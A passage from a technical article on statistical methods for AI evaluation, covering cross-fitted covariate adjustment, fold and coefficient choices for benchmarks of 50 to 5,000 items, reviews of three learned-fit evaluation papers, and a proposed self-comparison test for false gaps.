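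| Setting | Validation loss, chosen in advance | Best statistic found in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −2.9% | −35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 13.6% | −38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.1% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −5.8% | −41.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 17.8% | −18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 14.5% | 34.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −2.1% | −28.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-Tiny | 7.0% | −4.5% |
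| Tiny-ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 4.7% | 30.5% |

The figures are the share of variance removed, so a negative number means added variance. Searching added variance in six of the nine settings.

Chance correlations are large enough to explain this. If 672 statistics were independent noise, the best of them would typically have a squared correlation of about 25% with final accuracy on 40 runs. Applying its coefficient to new runs would add about 25% to the variance. The best real statistics for ViT-Tiny had squared correlations of 23% to 30%, so a search on 40 runs could easily select a useless one. Statistics from real logs are correlated with one another, so the risk is somewhat lower than this calculation suggests.

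Huang repeated the comparison within five families of statistics, giving 45 combinations of family and setting. When the statistic was chosen using all 50 runs, the adjustment appeared to reduce variance in 44 of the 45 combinations. That count is biased upward because the same runs were used to choose the statistic and to evaluate it. When the statistic was chosen using only the training folds, the adjustment increased variance in 39 of the 45.

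A safer option is to summarize each family by its first principal component, the weighted combination of its statistics that varies most between runs. This doesn't use final accuracy to choose anything. It reduced variance in six settings, by as much as 34.0%, but increased it by 17.6% in the worst setting. Two or three components per family did worse than one.

### Narrower intervals without more precision

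The changes in variance are good evidence of how much power is lost by estimating an adjustment, but the narrower intervals are weaker evidence of a gain in power. Huang always reports the raw difference in mean accuracy and changes only its standard error. Changing the standard error doesn't change how much that difference varies between sets of runs, so a narrower interval around it should miss the true value more often.

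The main coverage check can't settle this, because it draws subsets of the 50 runs and tests whether each interval contains the average of those same 50. A more informative check splits one network's 50 runs into two groups of 25 and tests whether the groups differ, so any significant difference is a false positive. The false positive rate averaged 5.2% with the adjustment and 4.9% without it. It reached 7.1% for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, where the adjustment removed 13.6% of the variance. Understating the variance by 13.6% would produce a false positive rate of about 6.8%.

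To gain real precision, the evaluator has to adjust the estimate as well, which requires the statistic's average over a larger set of runs. Extra runs stopped a third of the way through training could provide that average. More precision would have made no practical difference for these nine pairs, because the gaps were between 1.0 and 12.3 points and no interval at 50 runs extended more than 0.23 points either side of the estimate.

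In a benchmark, the evaluator usually knows the covariates of every item, including those the reference AI model never answered, so the adjustment can correct for an unusually easy or hard subset.

### Benchmarks of 50, 500 and 5,000 items

The rule extends to several covariates. If they explain a share $r^2$ of the variance in the reference's scores, a least-squares adjustment multiplies that variance by

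$$(1-r^2)\left(1+\frac{p}{n_{\text{train}}-p-1}\right),$$

which is less than 1 when $r^2 > p/(n_{\text{train}}-1)$. The table gives this threshold for five folds, along with the smallest gap detectable with 80% power when each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Items | Detectable gap | Threshold, 3 coefficients | Threshold, 10 coefficients | Threshold, 100 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
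| 50 | 19.8 points | 7.7% | 26% | No unique fit |
| 500 | 6.3 points | 0.8% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 0.08% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

With 50 items, an evaluator should usually make no adjustment if the AI models answered the same items or random subsets. If the models answered different mixes of items, some adjustment is necessary, but the data can support only about two or three broad groups or a logistic curve in one covariate. Ten folds or leave-one-out make sense because each fit takes almost no time and every extra training score helps. Running both AI models on the same items would help more than any choice of folds.

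With 500 items, five folds and about ten coefficients are a reasonable default. A learner with a hundred effective coefficients has to explain a quarter of the variance to match the power of an unadjusted comparison, and using ten folds instead of five barely changes that threshold. A lasso or ridge penalty is a compromise when many covariates might matter a little. The evaluator should choose the covariates before seeing the scores.

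With 5,000 items, flexible learners add little variance. A fit with 100 coefficients has a residual variance of about $1.04\,\sigma^2$ with two folds and $1.03\,\sigma^2$ with five, so five folds are enough. Extra computing time is better used to repeat the division into folds than to add more folds.

These sizes assume unrelated items. If the conclusion is about new families, the number of families limits how many folds and covariates the evaluator can use. SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, so it allows at most 12 folds. A benchmark of 5,000 items generated from 50 templates belongs in the first row of the table for any covariate that is constant within a template.

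## Results from AI evaluations that adjust scores with learned fits

Evaluators of language models often have plenty of answers but few reliable grades. Three methods use a learned fit to get more information from those grades. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an AI model's accuracy with help from its verdicts on other models' solutions. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI models from human votes. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy for each type of item with a method called LACE.

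| Study | What the evaluator learns | Protection against overfitting | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The chance of a correct answer, given a verdict on two other solutions | Five folds in simulations, a fixed language model on benchmarks | 15 to 100 graded items per benchmark |
| Frauen and colleagues | The chance of each vote for a pair of AI models, given the prompt | Cross-fitting | 32,980 prompts, 20 AI models |
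| Zhang and colleagues | How strongly cheap signals predict correctness for each type of item | Few coefficients and a ridge penalty | 50 to 200 graded items out of 500, on eight benchmarks |

### Verdicts on other models' solutions

An AI model that can't solve a problem may still recognize the better of two solutions. Dong and colleagues therefore ask the AI model under evaluation to compare two solutions written by other AI models. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it answered question $X_i$ correctly, and let $Z_i$ be the two solutions and its verdict. The evaluator learns $\hat\tau(x,z)$, the chance of a correct answer given both the question and the comparison. Averaging $\hat\tau$ over many fresh comparisons on the same question gives $\hat m(x)$. The estimated accuracy is

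$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(Y_i+\hat m^{(-k)}(X_i)-\hat\tau^{(-k)}(X_i,Z_i)\right).$$

If $\hat m$ is 0.7 for a question and $\hat\tau$ is 0.8 after a comparison, the comparison suggests the attempt was lucky, and the question contributes its score minus 0.1.

The evaluator generates the comparisons and can produce as many as needed, so the two predictions cancel on average for any out-of-fold fit. A bad fit adds noise but no bias, as it does when items are assigned at random.

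In simulations with three artificial AI models and five folds, Dong and colleagues' method ranked the models correctly more often than the plain average did. Its advantage grew as the outputs became noisier. They compared the method only with the plain average and with a version that used the true $m$, so the simulations don't measure how much the folds helped.

Benchmarks such as AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, are too small to train a fit on questions and solutions. For these, Dong and colleagues use an existing language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to predict the chance of a correct answer. Its parameters and instructions don't depend on the grades, so no folds are necessary. Folds would be necessary if the evaluator put graded answers from the same benchmark into the prompt, as with the tables supplied to TabPFN.

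This method was tested on ten AI models, using part of each benchmark and taking the score on the whole benchmark as the true value. The table gives the average absolute error over the ten models, calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Items used | Plain average | Both solutions from GPT-5 mini | Solutions from GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
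| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 points | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

The adjusted estimate was closer to the truth in 53 of 60 cases, an apparently large gain that is hard to reconcile with how the method works. The adjustment can remove only the luck in an AI model's answers to the chosen questions, not the luck in which questions were chosen, because the predictions cancel on easy and hard questions alike. On GPQA Diamond, the mean squared error fell by about 70%. For the method to produce that reliably, luck in the answers would have to account for at least 70% of the variance in scores, and the method would have to recover nearly all of that luck from the verdicts.

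The method reduces variance only if the comparison provides information about the particular answer that the question alone does not. If the evaluator gets the answer and the verdict in separate calls to the AI model, their random variation is independent given the question. The true $\tau$ then equals $m$, and the method does not reduce variance. Dong and colleagues argue that using the same AI model for both creates the necessary dependence, but their simulations produce it with a shared noise term that separate calls to a real AI model do not have.

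The scores in the table appear to come from one subset of each benchmark, and the ten AI models probably answered the same questions, so the 60 cases are far from independent. Repeating the comparison on many random subsets would show whether the gain is real.

Greater precision would also not resolve some disagreements between evaluators. Dong and colleagues cite scores of 40.2%, 55.7% and 65.2% for the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on GPQA Diamond, and measured 59.1% themselves. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the standard error of each score is at most about 3.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain a range of 25 points. Different prompts or settings are a more likely cause.

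### Rankings from human votes

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena show people two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. Analysts usually fit the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one strength and uses the difference in strengths to determine the odds of winning. The ranking can be biased if preferences don't fit this assumption, for instance if A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

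Frauen and colleagues instead learn the probability of a win, a loss or a tie for each pair of AI models on each prompt. From these probabilities they calculate one of several ranking scores:

- The Borda score is an AI model's average chance of beating the others.
- The Bradley–Terry projection finds the strengths that best match the learned log-odds, even if the formula isn't exactly right.
- Rank centrality imagines a rater who keeps switching between AI models according to the preference probabilities, and measures how much time the rater spends on each.

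The estimator adds a correction to the average predicted score. For each vote, it subtracts the out-of-fold predicted vote probability from the vote, divides by the chance that the pair would be selected for a vote on that prompt, and multiplies by how sensitive the ranking score is to the vote probability. The evaluator cross-fits the vote probabilities, and also the selection chances if they are unknown.

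Frauen and colleagues tested the correction on artificial votes with five covariates. They fitted the probabilities with boosted decision trees tuned inside the training folds. The table gives the results for 3,000 observations over 100 simulations.

| Ranking score | Error without correction | Error with correction | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.10 | 0.05 | 15% | 97% |
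| Bradley–Terry projection | 0.22 | 0.08 | 5% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5% | 95% |

Both versions used the same cross-fitted probabilities, so the experiment isolates the effect of the correction. Without the correction, nominal 95% intervals almost never contained the true value, even though every prediction was out-of-fold. More data didn't help, as coverage was slightly higher with only 1,000 observations, at 9% to 17%.

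Coverage with the correction was lowest for the Bradley–Terry projection, at only 85% with 2,000 observations. A Borda score is an average of probabilities, so its remaining bias is a product of two errors, as for the adjusted mean gap. The Bradley–Terry projection uses log-odds, which are a curved function of probability, and this may explain its lower coverage. The curvature adds a bias term proportional to the squared error in the vote probabilities, which remains even if the evaluator knows exactly how pairs were selected.

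An evaluator can also add an automatic judge's prediction to the fit as another covariate. In the simulations, better judges reduced the error. A rule for choosing which pairs to send to human raters, which favored uncertain and influential pairs, had 4% to 15% less error than random selection, but these differences were well within the margins of error over 50 simulations.

On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the rankings mostly agreed with an earlier published ranking, and the Bradley–Terry projection differed from it most. The intervals without the correction had almost no width. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this test can't confirm that the wider, corrected intervals have the right coverage. There are also few votes for each pair of AI models, even with 32,980 prompts. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so one vote per prompt gives about 174 votes per pair, while more than 100 covariates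 describe the prompts.

### Accuracy by type of item

LACE estimates how accuracy varies with a known feature of the items, such as difficulty level or question length. The evaluator has grades for a random subset of the items and easily obtained signals for all of them. Zhang and colleagues use six signals: an AI judge's average score, the disagreement between the judge's scores under three prompts, the evaluated model's stated confidence, and the judge's three comparisons of that model's answer with those of other AI models.

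For items of type $z$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta(z)=\bar Y_L(z)-\hat\beta(z)^\top\left(\bar S_L(z)-\bar S_T(z)\right),$$

where $\bar Y_L$ is the average grade on the labeled items, $\bar S_L$ and $\bar S_T$ are the average signals on the labeled items and on all items, and $\hat\beta$ contains one coefficient per signal. When the item feature is continuous, these are weighted averages over nearby items. Suppose the AI model solves 60% of the labeled items at some difficulty, and its average judge score on them is 0.2 standard deviations higher than on all items at that difficulty. With a coefficient of 0.3, the estimate is $0.60-0.3\times0.2=0.54$. The labeled items were probably a little easier than the rest.

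The evaluator learns $\hat\beta$ from the same grades that enter $\bar Y_L$, without folds. This would be risky for a flexible reference fit, but centering by subtracting $\bar S_T$ makes it defensible here. The labeled items are a random subset, so $\bar S_L-\bar S_T$ is zero on average, and any coefficient chosen in advance gives the right answer on average, even if the judge is badly biased. The choice of coefficient affects only the precision.

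Learning the coefficient from the same grades adds an error of

$$-\left(\hat\beta(z)-\beta^\star(z)\right)^\top\left(\bar S_L(z)-\bar S_T(z)\right),$$

where $\beta^\star$ is the best possible coefficient. Again, this is a product of two small errors. With 100 labeled items of one type and one standardized signal, the first is typically about 0.05 and the second about 0.1, so their product is half a percentage point. The standard error of the plain average is up to 5 points. Six signals increase the product to a little over one point, which adds about 6% to the variance.

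The ridge penalty keeps the coefficients from becoming large when there are few labels or when two signals are nearly the same. If the signals seem useless, the penalty shrinks the coefficients toward zero, and the estimate approaches the plain average of the grades. Too large a penalty makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change what the method estimates.

A small bias can remain because the same labeled items determine both parts of the product, and a standard error calculated from the same-sample residuals could be too small. Zhang and colleagues do not report coverage for confidence intervals, so their experiments support the accuracy of the estimates but not of any error bars.

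### How much LACE gains

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B) on eight benchmarks with 50, 100 and 200 labels. For each of the 72 combinations, they drew 100 random sets of labels and compared the estimates with the accuracy profile computed from all 500 grades. Relative efficiency is the plain local average's mean squared error divided by the method's.

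LACE's relative efficiency ranged from 2.73, for Qwen3 32B on MMLU with 200 labels, to 11.03, for Ministral 3B on HellaSwag with 200 labels. The typical error was therefore 40% to 70% smaller. The geometric mean of the relative efficiency was 5.5, and LACE did better than every alternative in all 72 combinations. When much cheaper AI models served as the judge and the strongest comparison model, the geometric mean was still 3.8 or 4.5.

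Some of the alternatives used cross-fitting. One predicted correctness with a two-fold logistic regression and added the average residual, which gave a relative efficiency of only 1.25. This doesn't show that cross-fitting is harmful, because the two methods use different kinds of fits, and with 50 labels each fold's regression was fit to only 25 grades.

Much of the advantage seems to come from letting the coefficients vary by item type, since using one set for all types reduced the relative efficiency from 5.5 to 1.6. On most of the benchmarks the item feature was text length, and it isn't obvious why the signals should mean such different things for short and long questions. An independent replication would be useful.

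The gain is also smaller for new items. The figures above describe accuracy on the 500 items in each benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. For accuracy on the wider population, the large-sample gain is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of items with labels and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in correctness that the signals explain within a type. With 200 labels out of 500, this can't exceed 2.5 however good the signals are, because the 500 items are themselves a sample. In simulations that redrew the items each time, LACE's relative efficiency averaged 2.1.

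Learning the coefficients noticeably increases error when each type has few labels. In a simulation with ten types, LACE's mean squared error was 55% higher than with the best coefficients at about 50 labels per type, and 13% higher at about 150. With a very large sample, the difference almost disappeared, as the product formula predicts.

Real benchmarks can have far fewer labels per type. ScienceQA covers 11 school grades, so 50 labels give an average of fewer than five per grade to fit six coefficients. When Zhang and colleagues estimated each grade separately, relative efficiency fell to between 0.34 and 0.65, worse than ignoring the signals. Sharing information between neighboring grades raised it to between 5.7 and 6.0, although the target was then a smoother profile. Cross-fitting would not have helped the separate estimates because it would have left even fewer labels for each fit.

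### No direct test of false gaps

None of the main experiments in these three papers compares how often the same fit, with and without folds, finds a gap between equal AI models. Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mostly measure how close an estimated accuracy is to the true value. Frauen and colleagues also measure coverage, but for preference scores and with cross-fitting in both versions. LACE has a version for the gap between two AI models that answered the same items, but Zhang and colleagues develop only its theory.

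Most of the evidence that same-sample fitting produces false gaps therefore comes from calculations and simulations. The audit of captioning metrics used real data but didn't count false gaps between AI models.

### Splitting one AI model into two

An evaluator could test this directly by comparing an AI model with itself. The experiment needs a benchmark that one AI model has attempted several times, preferably with graded scores and known item covariates:

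1. For each item, pick two of the attempts at random and call one A and the other R. The two fake AI models have the same score distribution on every item, so any gap between them is false.
2. Fit the reference distribution to all of R's scores, compare A and R with it, and record whether the difference is significant at the 5% level.
3. Do the same with five-fold cross-fitting, using the same learner and settings and keeping related items together.
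4. Repeat the random labeling 1,000 times and count the false gaps from each method.

A valid test should find false gaps in about 50 of the 1,000 labelings, or between 37 and 63 allowing for chance. If same-sample fitting produced many more false gaps than cross-fitting, that would be direct evidence that it does harm. Because the 1,000 labelings reuse the same attempts, the evaluator should repeat the experiment with several AI models and benchmarks.

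With least squares on shared items, the adjusted mean gap equals the raw difference, so an experiment that measured only the mean gap would show no problem. The experiment should also measure the log score, the share of unusual scores and the accuracy of a classifier. It should test learners ranging from a small table to a deep forest, and include a version in which A and R get different random halves of the items.

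Some suitable data probably exist already. For example, HEPToolBench's repeated runs would give ten pairs per AI model. Huang's check on two halves of one network's training runs uses the same idea, but without a learned reference distribution.

The false gaps would probably be smaller than in the example with 500 items and 100 coefficients, because attempts at the same item tend to succeed or fail together. The reduction on a real benchmark depends on how consistent the AI model is, so simulated scores can't show how large it would be.

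The same data could measure the loss of statistical power. If the AI model solves 60% of items scored right or wrong, changing a random tenth of A's failures to successes creates a true gap of 4 percentage points. The evaluator could then set each method's cutoff to give a 5% false positive rate when nothing has changed, and compare how often each method detects the gap.
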